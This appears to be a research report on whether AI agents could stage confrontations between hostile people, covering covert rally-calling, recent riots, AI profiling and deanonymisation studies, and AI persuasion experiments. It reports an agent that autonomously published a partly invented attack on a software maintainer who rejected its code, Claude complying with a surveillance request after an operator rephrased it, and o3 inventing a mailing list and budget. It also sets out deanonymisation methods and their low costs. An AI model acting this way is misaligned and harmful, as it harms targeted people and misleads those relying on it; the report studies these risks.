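These incidents frightened people and attracted a lot of news coverage, but none is known to have led to a clash between Jewish and Muslim residents. Payment makes vandalism far easier to arrange, since a few hired people can do it without feeling any hostility themselves. It doesn't do the same for a confrontation, because painting a memorial at night doesn't give angry people an opponent or a time and place to meet one.

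Police could also catch and question the recruits, whereas the people who called the Houston rallies stayed in Russia. The United States indicted 13 Russians over the agency's work but could not arrest people in St Petersburg. The convictions in Paris established who took part in the vandalism, but not whether it made anyone in France more hostile.

### Southport, Belfast and France

Recent riots involved far more violence than anything the agency organised. Rioters mostly attacked police, mosques, shops, homes and accommodation for asylum seekers rather than opposing crowds, so these cases are better evidence of how people end up on the street than of how two hostile groups meet.

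In July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, a town in north-west England. *'Civil war is coming'* (Raymond, 2026) recounts how false rumours spread online that the attacker, who was born in Wales, was a Muslim or an asylum seeker. The following evening a crowd attacked the town's mosque and injured more than 50 police officers. Riots then broke out across England and in Northern Ireland.

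Anti-immigration activists and influencers with large followings openly encouraged the anger, while anonymous accounts passed on times and places. The police inspectorate for England and Wales later found no compelling evidence that any one group had planned and coordinated the disorder. AI-made pictures also circulated, and one showing men in Muslim dress behind a crying child gained hundreds of thousands of views. Nobody has measured whether it brought anyone onto the street, and people who were already angry were probably the most likely to share it.

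On 7 August 2024, during the English riots, police prepared for more than 100 gatherings that a list had announced. Most never happened, even though the list had reached a national audience in the middle of the worst disorder for years. Police deployed thousands of officers, thousands of people came out to oppose the rioters, and courts had already begun to jail people for the earlier riots. It isn't possible to say which of these kept people at home, and some of the announced gatherings may never have had an organiser.

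Protests began in Belfast after a knife attack on the night of 8 June 2026. By the next night masked men were raiding homes, and rioters destroyed houses, buses and cars. Young people burned down an immigrant's grocery shop. Raymond reports that the protests were planned and inflamed online beforehand. Their promoters included Tommy Robinson, an English far-right activist, and Elon Musk, the owner of X, and the promotion was accompanied by calls to deport millions of immigrants. These promoters were famous and had enormous audiences, so they did not need fake identities.

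A year earlier, similar riots in Ballymena, Northern Ireland, lasted for weeks and injured more than 100 police officers. They began after prosecutors accused two 14-year-old Roma boys of attempted rape, but the authorities later dropped the charges. As in Southport, a mistaken or unproven belief about who was responsible made the violence worse, but local people already took the underlying accusation very seriously.

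The French riots of October 2026 grew out of demonstrations against rising living costs and declining public services, rather than a single crime. They became some of the worst violence in France for decades. The Yellow Vests, a protest movement dating from 2018, openly urged "mass disobedience". Politicians in France and Italy blamed foreign powers for their countries' riots, but Euronews' *No evidence foreign powers sparked Europe’s riots, but they exploited them* (2026) reported that there was no evidence for this.

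European Union analysts came to the same conclusion about France in an internal assessment covering 7 to 21 October. Reuters obtained the assessment, and The Straits Times published the Reuters story as *Covert Russian network exploited French riots on social media, EU report says* (2026). The analysts found that a covert Russian network called Operation Overload had spread videos that imitated Western news outlets. Some falsely claimed that migrants had raped protesters or that terrorist attacks were imminent. The analysts found no evidence that Moscow or anyone else had instigated or escalated the protests, and described the Russian activity as "the opportunistic exploitation of unrest".

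A separate assessment by the French foreign ministry compared the audiences on X for posts about the riots. It counted views of the ten most-viewed posts from each of three groups between 16 and 18 October.

| Source of the ten most-viewed posts | Views in three days |
| --- | --- |
| Officials, media and influencers linked to MAGA, Donald Trump's political movement | More than 49 million |
| Israeli officials, media and influencers | More than 35 million |
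| Pro-Russian accounts | 2.8 million |

The posts linked to MAGA had at least 17 times as many views as the pro-Russian ones. Views measure attention rather than influence, and they can come from anywhere in the world, so many of these viewers probably lived far from any French riot. The count also leaves out other platforms, where the Russian videos may have done better. "Pro-Russian" is a wider category than Operation Overload, so the covert network's share of the views on X could be even smaller. Reuters could not independently verify either assessment.

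President Emmanuel Macron drew the same distinction on 21 October, saying that no foreign interference was visible behind the protests but that there had been "foreign manipulation of information". He also criticised leaders for commenting on the riots on the basis of AI-made videos. There is no evidence that such videos influenced events in a particular street on a particular night, though such a local effect would be hard to detect in an analysis of two weeks of posts.

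### Bots without an audience

In August 2026 X announced it had found a network of roughly 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which had posted against American data centres. Local opposition to data centres was by then a major political issue in the United States, and the announcement seemed to offer foreign influence as an explanation. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, noted that polls already showed widespread opposition.

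*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, found at least 59 of the campaign's accounts in an archive of suspended accounts, and that none had received any engagement. A search for a hashtag shown in X's screenshots returned 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. X's announcement of the campaign, by contrast, had 3.2 million views.

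Linvill found fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, so some of the others might have had an audience. The posts he found were mostly links to news about an electricity auction, with some AI-made cartoons about energy bills. They were meant to influence opinion and did not ask anyone to gather. Linvill thinks X probably suspended the accounts before they could attract followers. They had much less time to grow than Heart of Texas did, so their failure may have had more to do with how quickly X caught them than with how persuasive they would have been.

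### Why some crowds came and others didn't

| Case | What set it off | Who openly called or encouraged people | Covert or AI-made contribution | Police and outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Houston, 2016 | A rally that the agency called | Local activists, for the counter-protest | The agency called and advertised both rallies | Police present; shouting but no violence |
| Southport, 2024 | Killings, then false rumours | Anti-immigration activists and influencers | AI-made pictures, effect unknown | Over 50 officers injured on the first night; later gatherings mostly failed |
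| Belfast, 2026 | A knife attack | Tommy Robinson, Elon Musk | Not established | Homes, buses and cars destroyed |
| France, 2026 | Living costs and public services | Demonstrators, including the Yellow Vests | Fake news videos, with no sign that they caused or escalated the riots | Police used tear gas; worst riots for decades |

These cases differ most clearly in their trigger. In Southport and Belfast, large crowds became violent within about a day of a shocking crime. In Houston nothing comparable had happened, and a dozen people came after at least two weeks of publicity. Covert operators could only exploit what had already happened, as after the assaults in Cologne, and they had to compete for attention with people like Musk. The provocations in Paris can be seen as attempts to manufacture a trigger, but they caused far less outrage than a killing does.

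Existing local networks also mattered. Houston's activists could bring out up to 100 people because they already knew one another, while Heart of Texas had no organisation in the city and brought out a dozen. New York already had an active protest movement. Twin Falls and Pittsburgh may have had nothing similar, but nobody has checked, and knowing that a rally failed makes it easy to assume the local network was weak.

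A trusted voice can be a celebrity or a friend. Chris Martin went to the Houston counter-protest because a friend invited him, and friends and relatives also influenced who joined the Dutch peace march. The agency had to imitate such trusted contacts with invented organisations. It worked best when real people passed the invitation on, as the local organisers of the Florida flash mobs did. This limits what a covert account can achieve alone, though an invented organisation can sometimes pass as real. BlackMattersUS seemed so genuine that Oh (2016), reporting on the New York march for the American broadcaster PBS, described it as a nonprofit news outlet.

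The effect of the police is the hardest to judge. In Houston, police guarded a dozen protesters against a much larger crowd, which probably helped keep the encounter verbal, though most such standoffs stay non-violent anyway. They had plenty of warning, because a call public enough to attract strangers can also reach the police. The first riot in Southport came a day after the killings, and officers could not hold back the crowd. By 7 August, police had had more than a week to prepare. Violence is therefore more likely when events move fast, but that is also when an organiser has the least control over them.

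### The attempts nobody hears about

These are the cases that somebody noticed, and they are a poor sample of all the attempts. A confrontation that makes the news leads journalists and senators to investigate. An event page that nobody responds to usually disappears without a trace. Suppose that a proportion s of all attempts succeed, and that the public learns of a successful attempt with probability a and a failed one with probability b. The share of successes among the known cases is then:

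known share = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

If 5 percent of attempts succeed, and the public hears about every success but only one failure in ten, about 34 percent of known attempts will be successes. Anyone who judged by the known cases would think attempts succeed about a third of the time.

The bias can also make success look rarer than it is, because the most successful covert operations might be mistaken for spontaneous local quarrels. If the public learned about every failure but only one success in ten, the same 5 percent success rate would look like about half of one percent. Local journalists covered the Houston protests live without much interest in who had called them. Facebook gave its first specific public warning about such Russian activity in September 2017, sixteen months later. Without the investigation into the presidential election, the Houston confrontation might still look like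 a local dispute.

Platforms have become better at finding fake accounts since then, and X caught some of the Chinese bots after two or three posts. But detection rates, like success rates, are unknown because nobody can count the accounts that platforms miss. Claims that foreign agents were behind a riot also deserve suspicion, because they can help governments avoid discussing living costs.

The agency's 130 events are the best available protection against both errors. Facebook found them by tracing the agency's accounts rather than starting from famous events, so the list includes failures as well as successes. It covers only one operator and the pages Facebook identified. Even so, finding out how many people came to each event, and whether any opponents met them, would give a better estimate of how often such attempts work than adding more famous cases would.

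## How well can AI agents find and profile people from public data?

The Internet Research Agency advertised a rally in Texas and didn't need to identify anyone, because people who wanted a rally came forward by themselves. Someone who wanted two particular people to fight would need to know who they are, roughly where they live and what they are angry about. AI agents can now find a good deal of this for a few dollars a person. But researchers have mostly measured this on people who were fairly easy to find, and even a correct profile doesn't show whom its subject would confront.

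### Guessing traits from posts

Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer people's location, occupation and income from ordinary text, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). Recent studies show that the accuracy of such guesses depends heavily on the trait and on how much the person has written.

Location matters most for a physical meeting. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test in which six models tried to locate the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from one week of their posts. The posts came from a 2010 collection with known coordinates, which Anthropic hid from the models. Anthropic defined a user's home as the place they had posted from most often.

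The best of the six models, Claude Mythos Preview, had a median error of 20.1 km, and the worst had one of 31.3 km. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, gave a median error of 727 km. An error of 20 km is often small enough to identify someone's metropolitan area, but far too large to find their street.

At least one model reliably placed 135 users, or 8 percent, within a kilometre of home. Anthropic attributes 23 of these results mostly to luck. Of the rest, 95 users had mentioned something like a street, a university hall or a named venue, and 17 revealed their location through dialect, local events or sports teams. So only about 7 percent of users revealed their neighbourhood in a week of posts. Anthropic had restricted the models' web searches to protect the users' privacy, and it expects unrestricted models to do better. A longer posting history would probably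 help too.

Photographs can be more revealing. Anthropic also asked models to locate 6,000 Flickr pictures without location data or search tools. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, and it placed 24 percent of the pictures within a kilometre of where they were taken. The best competitive players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places, have a median error of 151 km on a similar task. The comparison is loose because the players saw street scenes, but unlike the models, they could also look around.

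Politics is harder to judge. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that models could infer a forum user's political side, and that accuracy improved substantially when the researchers combined guesses from many of the user's posts and gave more weight to the confident ones. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), models read X accounts directly. For the real accounts, they got political orientation wrong more often than any other trait, although the sample was too small to establish firm differences.

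The poorest performance appears in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), which asked three models to guess demographic traits from individual posts. It found little evidence that any of them did better than always guessing the most common category. Two of the models also refused to answer for 76 to 99 percent of the posts, depending on the trait.

These findings are compatible, because a single post usually reveals little about its author. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) infers age, income and occupation by combining indirect clues from a person's whole posting history. A model can therefore learn a lot about someone who has posted for years under one name, but much less about someone who shows up only to insult a stranger, as many of the hostile commenters on Instagram did.

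### Naming the person behind an account

Lermen and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of whether an AI agent can identify the person behind a pseudonym. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The team removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a description of each user. The agent identified 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declined to guess in nearly all the other cases.

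| People the agent tried to identify | Share it named correctly | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 338 Hacker News users, with identifiers removed | 67% | 90% |
| Two smaller groups of Reddit users, with identifiers removed | 25–52% | 72–90% |
| 33 scientists in partly redacted interviews | 27% | 82% |

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours. Lermen and colleagues emphasise this saving because the agent mostly used clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise. Investigators could already unmask a few valuable targets, but they could not afford to unmask thousands of ordinary people.

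The result for Hacker News probably overstates how well the agent would do in general. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and they may reveal more in their posts than someone who is. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this. The scientists are a more realistic case, because Anthropic had redacted their interviews before publishing them. But the scientists had described their research, so the agent could search for matching papers. The team also had to judge by hand whether the agent had identified the right scientists, so those figures are less certain.

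In a second set of tests, Lermen and colleagues measured how much the amount of shared information matters. They split the activity of each of 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films into two artificial accounts and asked a model to match them. At 90 percent precision, it matched 3.1 percent of users whose two accounts had only one film in common, but 48.1 percent of those with ten or more in common.

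The number of candidates mattered less. Given a LinkedIn profile, the system had to find the same person's Hacker News account. At 90 percent precision, it found 68 percent of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. The team extrapolates to 27 percent among 100 million candidates, but that pool is about a thousand times larger than any they tested.

All these tests assume that the right person is somewhere in the data. Many people who quarrel online may have no professional profile or published work that would identify them. Lermen and colleagues therefore also calculate what happens when matches are rare:

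precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match in the data. T is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, and M is the share it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a match that the system matches to someone.

Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. That requires F to be about one in a million or less. The team estimated F from roughly 5,000 accounts, so the system must have made no false matches among them at the strictest setting. If F were really one in 5,000, there would still be about a 37 percent chance of seeing no false matches, and the true precision would be about 4 percent. The sample is too small to tell whether the precision would be 90 percent or 4 percent.

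### Putting the pieces together

Building a profile means collecting facts from several places and deciding how they relate. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier work by Du and colleagues, whose AutoProfiler extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92 percent accuracy. They also cite Heiding and colleagues, whose agents built comprehensive profiles of 88 percent of their targets from public information. The agents then wrote deceptive emails that people clicked on about as often as those written by human experts.

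In a test closer to this report's subject, Anthropic generated fictional social media data about protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. It asked models to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and to sort people into targets of interest, their close associates and bystanders. A typical sample contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview produced its full assessment in about 11 minutes.

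Mythos Preview was also the most accurate model on both tasks. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, linked accounts about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium samples but fell behind on the hard ones. This makes misuse harder to prevent, because no company can ban someone who runs such a model on their own computer. Anthropic warns that its invented posts were repetitive and unnatural, so the test is more useful for ranking the models than for predicting how they would do with a real movement.

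A profile can be wrong even when the reasoning behind it looks convincing. In the location test, one user's memorial post included a grandmother's surname. Two models searched genealogy records for the surname and found the family's metropolitan area, but the user lived about 90 km away.

Most of the revealing information about a person may be in a few posts. Khan and colleagues' system records which posts it relied on for each conclusion. Removing those posts reduced the system's success much more than removing the same number at random. People might therefore be able to protect their privacy by deleting or rewriting only a handful of posts.

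### What governments and criminals have done with it

Actual misuse has relied much more on private and stolen data than these tests do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, states or their contractors used Claude to find and monitor dissidents.

| Operation | Purpose | Main data |
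| --- | --- | --- |
| A commercial surveillance platform for the Gulf | Sort users by location, demographic group and attitude to the Iranian government | Social media posts |
| A Chinese religious affairs unit | Compile dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Social media and other sources in several languages |
| Chinese police and state security offices | Monitor petitioners at home and activists abroad | Online posts and a government surveillance database |
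| A China-based operation in Syria | Find and recruit informants on Uyghur soldiers | More than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels |
| Two units linked to Iranian security forces | Identify and track opponents | 155,216 tweets, state identity records and a malicious browser extension |
| A platform for Mali's intelligence service | Produce a dossier on any phone number | Intercepted calls and texts, and state registries |
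| A French-speaking hacktivist's doxxing site | Look up people linked to a political movement by name | Stolen databases |

Public posts were often sufficient to pick out accounts and sort them by opinion. One of the Iranian units narrowed its set of 155,216 tweets to 39 named opposition and diaspora accounts. The commercial platform gave Claude about 25 posts at a time, and Claude estimated each writer's location and political leaning, with a confidence rating. Anthropic does not report how often any of these estimates were right. It caught the platform at the pilot stage and had found no sign of its use against real people.

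Operators who needed a legal identity, a phone number or a record of someone's movements mostly had access that an ordinary person lacks. The Malian platform covered about 25 million SIM cards, and the Iranian units logged people's national identity numbers and criminal records in a shared state system. An individual with an AI agent and a web browser couldn't get most of this access.

One hacktivist built the doxxing site, fafsearch, without a state's resources. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist used Claude to break into political parties, media organisations and their suppliers, and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. One intrusion yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The site combined the stolen data with older leaks, including national health identifiers and data from breaches of the justice system, into tens of millions of searchable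 rows.

As Anthropic describes it, Claude helped with the hacking and wrote the site's software, and the site did not rely on inference from public posts. The case therefore provides little evidence about how much an agent can deduce from what people choose to publish. It shows instead that a determined person may not need to deduce anything, because leaked records can supply exact names and political affiliations.

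Claude's refusals only partly limited these operations. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests to profile people but helped build much of their surveillance software. In one of the Chinese cases, it first refused to write a report, but after the operator rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such misuse is. Anthropic could also see only what the operators did with Claude. As far as it reports, none of the operators was trying to bring hostile people together in the street.

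### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent used public information to attack Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change to matplotlib's code, and Shambaugh had rejected it because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. The agent then published an 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

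Shambaugh describes the incident in a series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of which the AI Incident Database has reprinted. The agent went through his record of code contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and searched the wider internet for personal information. It mixed real facts with invented ones. The agent needed very little skill at finding people, since Shambaugh works on the project under his real name and the agent already had a dispute with him.

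It is less clear whether anyone told the agent to do this. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. The operator said the agent ran with little supervision and that a typical instruction was "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file contained the description "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down when it was right. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI.

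The timing supports him, because the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. But the operator could have sent it a message at any point, and no outsider has seen the full logs. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and notes that Moltbook, a social network for such agents, had contained plenty of human activity presented as impressive AI behaviour.

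*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. The team ran several agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, the same software that MJ Rathbun used, and found that the agents rarely took the initiative without explicit instructions. They usually asked their owners what to do next. Technical faults may have contributed, but the team saw no increase in initiative after fixing its setup.

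The two accounts may be compatible, because MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to schedule its own work and answer people without asking. That would explain why it replied, but not why its reply was a personal attack. Most likely, a human gave the agent broad freedom and a combative personality, and the agent chose the target and the method itself. If so, the agent didn't act entirely on its own, but the attack could still have happened without the operator wanting it.

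The known consequences were all online. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the incident in an article that it had to retract because it contained quotations an AI had invented. The agent apologised, and its account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

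Shambaugh reports no threats, visits or physical harm. He had already removed his personal information from data brokers, and he recognised early that the author was not an obsessive human who might come after him. The agent also never asked anyone to confront him. The case shows that an agent can turn public information into an effective personal attack, but not whether such an attack would lead an angry reader to go to the target's home.

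### From a profile to a confrontation

These abilities matter much more for quarrels between individuals than between rival groups, which often announce where they will gather. If two people quarrel under pseudonyms and an agent can name each with the 67 percent success rate from Hacker News, it will name both correctly about 45 percent of the time. At the 27 percent rate for scientists, it will name both correctly about 7 percent of the time.

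Cost is no longer much of a barrier. In the earlier example, only one flagged quarrel in 556 would lead to a physical incident. Trying to name both people in all 556 would take 1,112 searches, costing roughly $1,100 to $4,400 at Lermen and colleagues' prices. A human investigator who needed only two hours per person would take more than a year of full-time work.

But an instigator would still not know which of these people would fight. In the Dutch study of the peace movement, only one in 18 opponents of the missiles marched, so even a model that read everyone's opinion perfectly could not have relied on it to predict who would march. Opinion is probably an even worse guide to who would seek out an enemy, because marching was lawful and most of the marchers' neighbours approved of it.

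Accurate facts can also be misleading. Tevin posed with a borrowed pistol so that people would leave him alone. A profile of him would have listed his gang ties, his rivals and his apparent gun, and each might have raised an estimate of how likely he was to attack someone. None of the profiling studies checked its profiles against what people later did offline.

Errors also accumulate when a prediction relies on a profile. Suppose a profile contains five facts, each with a 90 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, all five facts will be right 59 percent of the time, and the profiles of both people in a quarrel will be fully correct 35 percent of the time. The strict classifier from the earlier section has a precision of about 9 percent, so only about 3 percent of the quarrels it flags would both lead to a fight and come with two correct profiles.

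Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a wrong name makes most of the other facts wrong too. The agent wrongly named 25 people as Hacker News users, and so attributed someone else's posts to each of them. An instigator who relied on such a match might send one side of a quarrel after a stranger. That could endanger the stranger, who would not know about the quarrel and would have no reason to meet anyone.

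## Can AI agents get people to act and turn up?

An instigator who knew exactly who hated whom would still have to persuade them to act in person. In the illustrative chain at the start, contact moved hostile people to act only 2% of the time, so a better persuader would raise the risk far more than a better profiler. In experiments, AI systems are already very good persuaders, at least when the act takes a few minutes and no travel. There is much less evidence about more demanding acts.

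### Changing what people say they think

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and skilled people changed opinions on British policy in typed conversations. The people included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved agreement by 8.3 percentage points and the AI moved it by about 13.

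The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the team limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The participants were in a paid study and stayed for a median of 14 minutes, so a stranger's private message might not get the same attention as these long replies.

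The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the team contacted again after a median of ten months. A decline over months would hardly matter to someone trying to gather a crowd within a week, but the study doesn't show how much of the effect was left after a few days.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion when people choose their own topics. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and paid them to use it regularly. For some, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

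Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive three-question measure detected a covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations, but the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the topic. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on those it did reach by dividing the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who heard the assigned argument:

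effect on people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Even so, users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

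An instigator's agent would face a different situation from either group in this experiment. The chatbot hid its purpose, but everybody knew it was a chatbot. An agent posing as a fellow activist could argue openly and hide only that it was an AI. It would have the advantage of an open conversation, provided that people agreed to have one and didn't find out they were talking to an AI.

### Donations and petitions

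In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people would give away money. Each of the 2,888 participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, chatted with one of 18 professional canvassers, or had a conversation about a neutral topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Afterwards, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

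The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The 14.7 pence difference is well established, but the ratio is less certain because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, and the team did not test whether an AI limited to human speed would have raised more than they did.

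The money was real, but donating it was very easy. Participants had just received the pound, the charity was well known, and they could give without leaving the screen. When the team gave them a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

Signing a petition takes a little more commitment. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if people went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

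The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, so this is only weak evidence that the effects are unrelated. But the strategy that worked best for changing opinions, filling the conversation with information about the issue, was also the worst of eight for getting signatures.

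Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. This is the more worrying pattern for staged confrontations, because an agent would look for people who were already hostile, whose minds it wouldn't need to change. A test that measures only opinion change could therefore miss an agent's ability to get people to act.

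However, the participants signed or donated within minutes of the conversation, while the AI was in effect still present. Someone who agrees to come to a gathering has to remember it, stay willing for hours or days, and then travel. In the Dutch petition campaign, about 30 percent of those who intended to sign never did. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the acts they measured as relatively undemanding.

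The choice of strategy also made little difference to signing, with effects ranging from 16.2 to 23.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to have the conversation at all.

### Voting, and how many people reply

Voting usually requires making a trip or filling out a form, and researchers can check official records to see who voted. Campaigns have tried for decades to raise turnout, so the results of ordinary messages are a useful benchmark.

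| Contact | Election | Extra voters per 1,000 people contacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text messages | United States, 2018 | 2.5 |
| Automated phone calls | United States, 2014 | 3 |
| A chatbot's reminder to its own users | United States, 2019 | 18 |

The figure for texts comes from Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*, and the figure for calls comes from Kling and Stratmann. The third comes from Mann's *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (2020), which studied Resistbot, a political chatbot that reminded people to vote and told them where and when. Its users had already chosen to use a political service, which probably explains much of the difference. Resistbot was also far simpler than today's language models, so its larger effect doesn't show how much a more persuasive machine would add to turnout.

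Messages about friends seem to raise turnout more than information alone. Bond and colleagues (2012) tested election messages on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional elections. According to *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), messages showing people which of their friends had voted raised turnout, while purely informational messages had no detectable effect. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found an increase in voting, even though such messages usually have less effect in widely discussed elections.

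The Facebook messages named people the reader knew. An AI agent with invented accounts could claim that thousands of people were coming, but none of those accounts would belong to the reader's friends.

Experiments on whether modern language models increase voting have had mixed results, and they rely on self-reports. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californians a chatbot that answered questions about the November 2024 referendums, and found no clear effect on whether they reported voting. A voter guide described in Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* increased the intention to vote among 2,474 people in California and Texas. Both tools were meant to inform people rather than get them to vote. No known experiment has used a modern language model and checked turnout against official records.

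Campaigns have begun to use AI on a large scale. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million people and invited them to chat with a virtual assistant. Just over 10,000 (about 0.9 percent) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but that doesn't show that the assistant brought anyone to the polls.

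*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports another firm's claim that it sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, also about one per hundred texts. The firm says 5 to 10 percent of people respond. Both rates could be right if it texted each person several times, but they come from a company selling the service.

These reply rates take away most of the advantage seen in the experiments, so a persuasive agent may turn out no more voters than a plain reminder. If each of the 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin had raised the chance of voting by 19.7 points, the larger of the two petition effects, the result would be 1,970 extra voters, or about 1.8 for every 1,000 people texted. Ordinary texts produced more than that in 2018, although the Wisconsin estimate leaves out any effect on people who read the message and didn't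 reply.

### Twenty-three guests in a park

The best-documented attempt by AI agents to gather a crowd took place in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the organisation AI Digest. Far more capable models have since replaced the ones involved. In the Village, several language models pursue long projects for about two hours a day. Each has its own computer, internet access and a place in a shared group chat. In May 2025, four agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest let them choose the goal, and the idea of a 100-person event came from a suggestion on Twitter.

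The agents spent the first weeks looking for a venue. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 took charge of the search, invented a budget and sent one email to a venue in 26 days. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet began negotiating with another venue before finding out that it cost $7,500. The agents also considered phoning a library, but none of them could speak on the phone. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, one of the organisers eventually told them to stop looking, pick a public park and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

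o3 then invented a mailing list of 93 people. The other agents recorded it in their memories as real, and all four spent four days searching for it while humans repeatedly told them that it had never existed. Their links to the sign-up form didn't work until visitors to the chat taught them to paste addresses instead of retyping them. Two days before the event they had no confirmed guests that they knew of. Claude Opus 4, which had joined the group partway through, then looked at the form and found eight people who had already signed up.

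The agents still needed a human to run the event. Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed to do it. Sonnet had meanwhile asked for help on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo, who works for an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, volunteered the day before the event. Sonnet replied within 15 minutes with the time, the place and a description of her tasks.

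On 18 June 2025, 23 people came. Schiavo read the story aloud, the guests voted on what should happen next, and Opus repaired a missing part of the story while the group waited. The agents tried to order Schiavo a pizza but couldn't because they had no credit card.

It isn't clear how many guests the agents attracted themselves. Schiavo writes in *Primary Hope* that the guests were mostly people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, along with others interested in AI safety. One guest said they had flown in from Texas. Sonnet's Twitter account had more than 400 followers by the following month, but some of the guests may have come because a friend was hosting.

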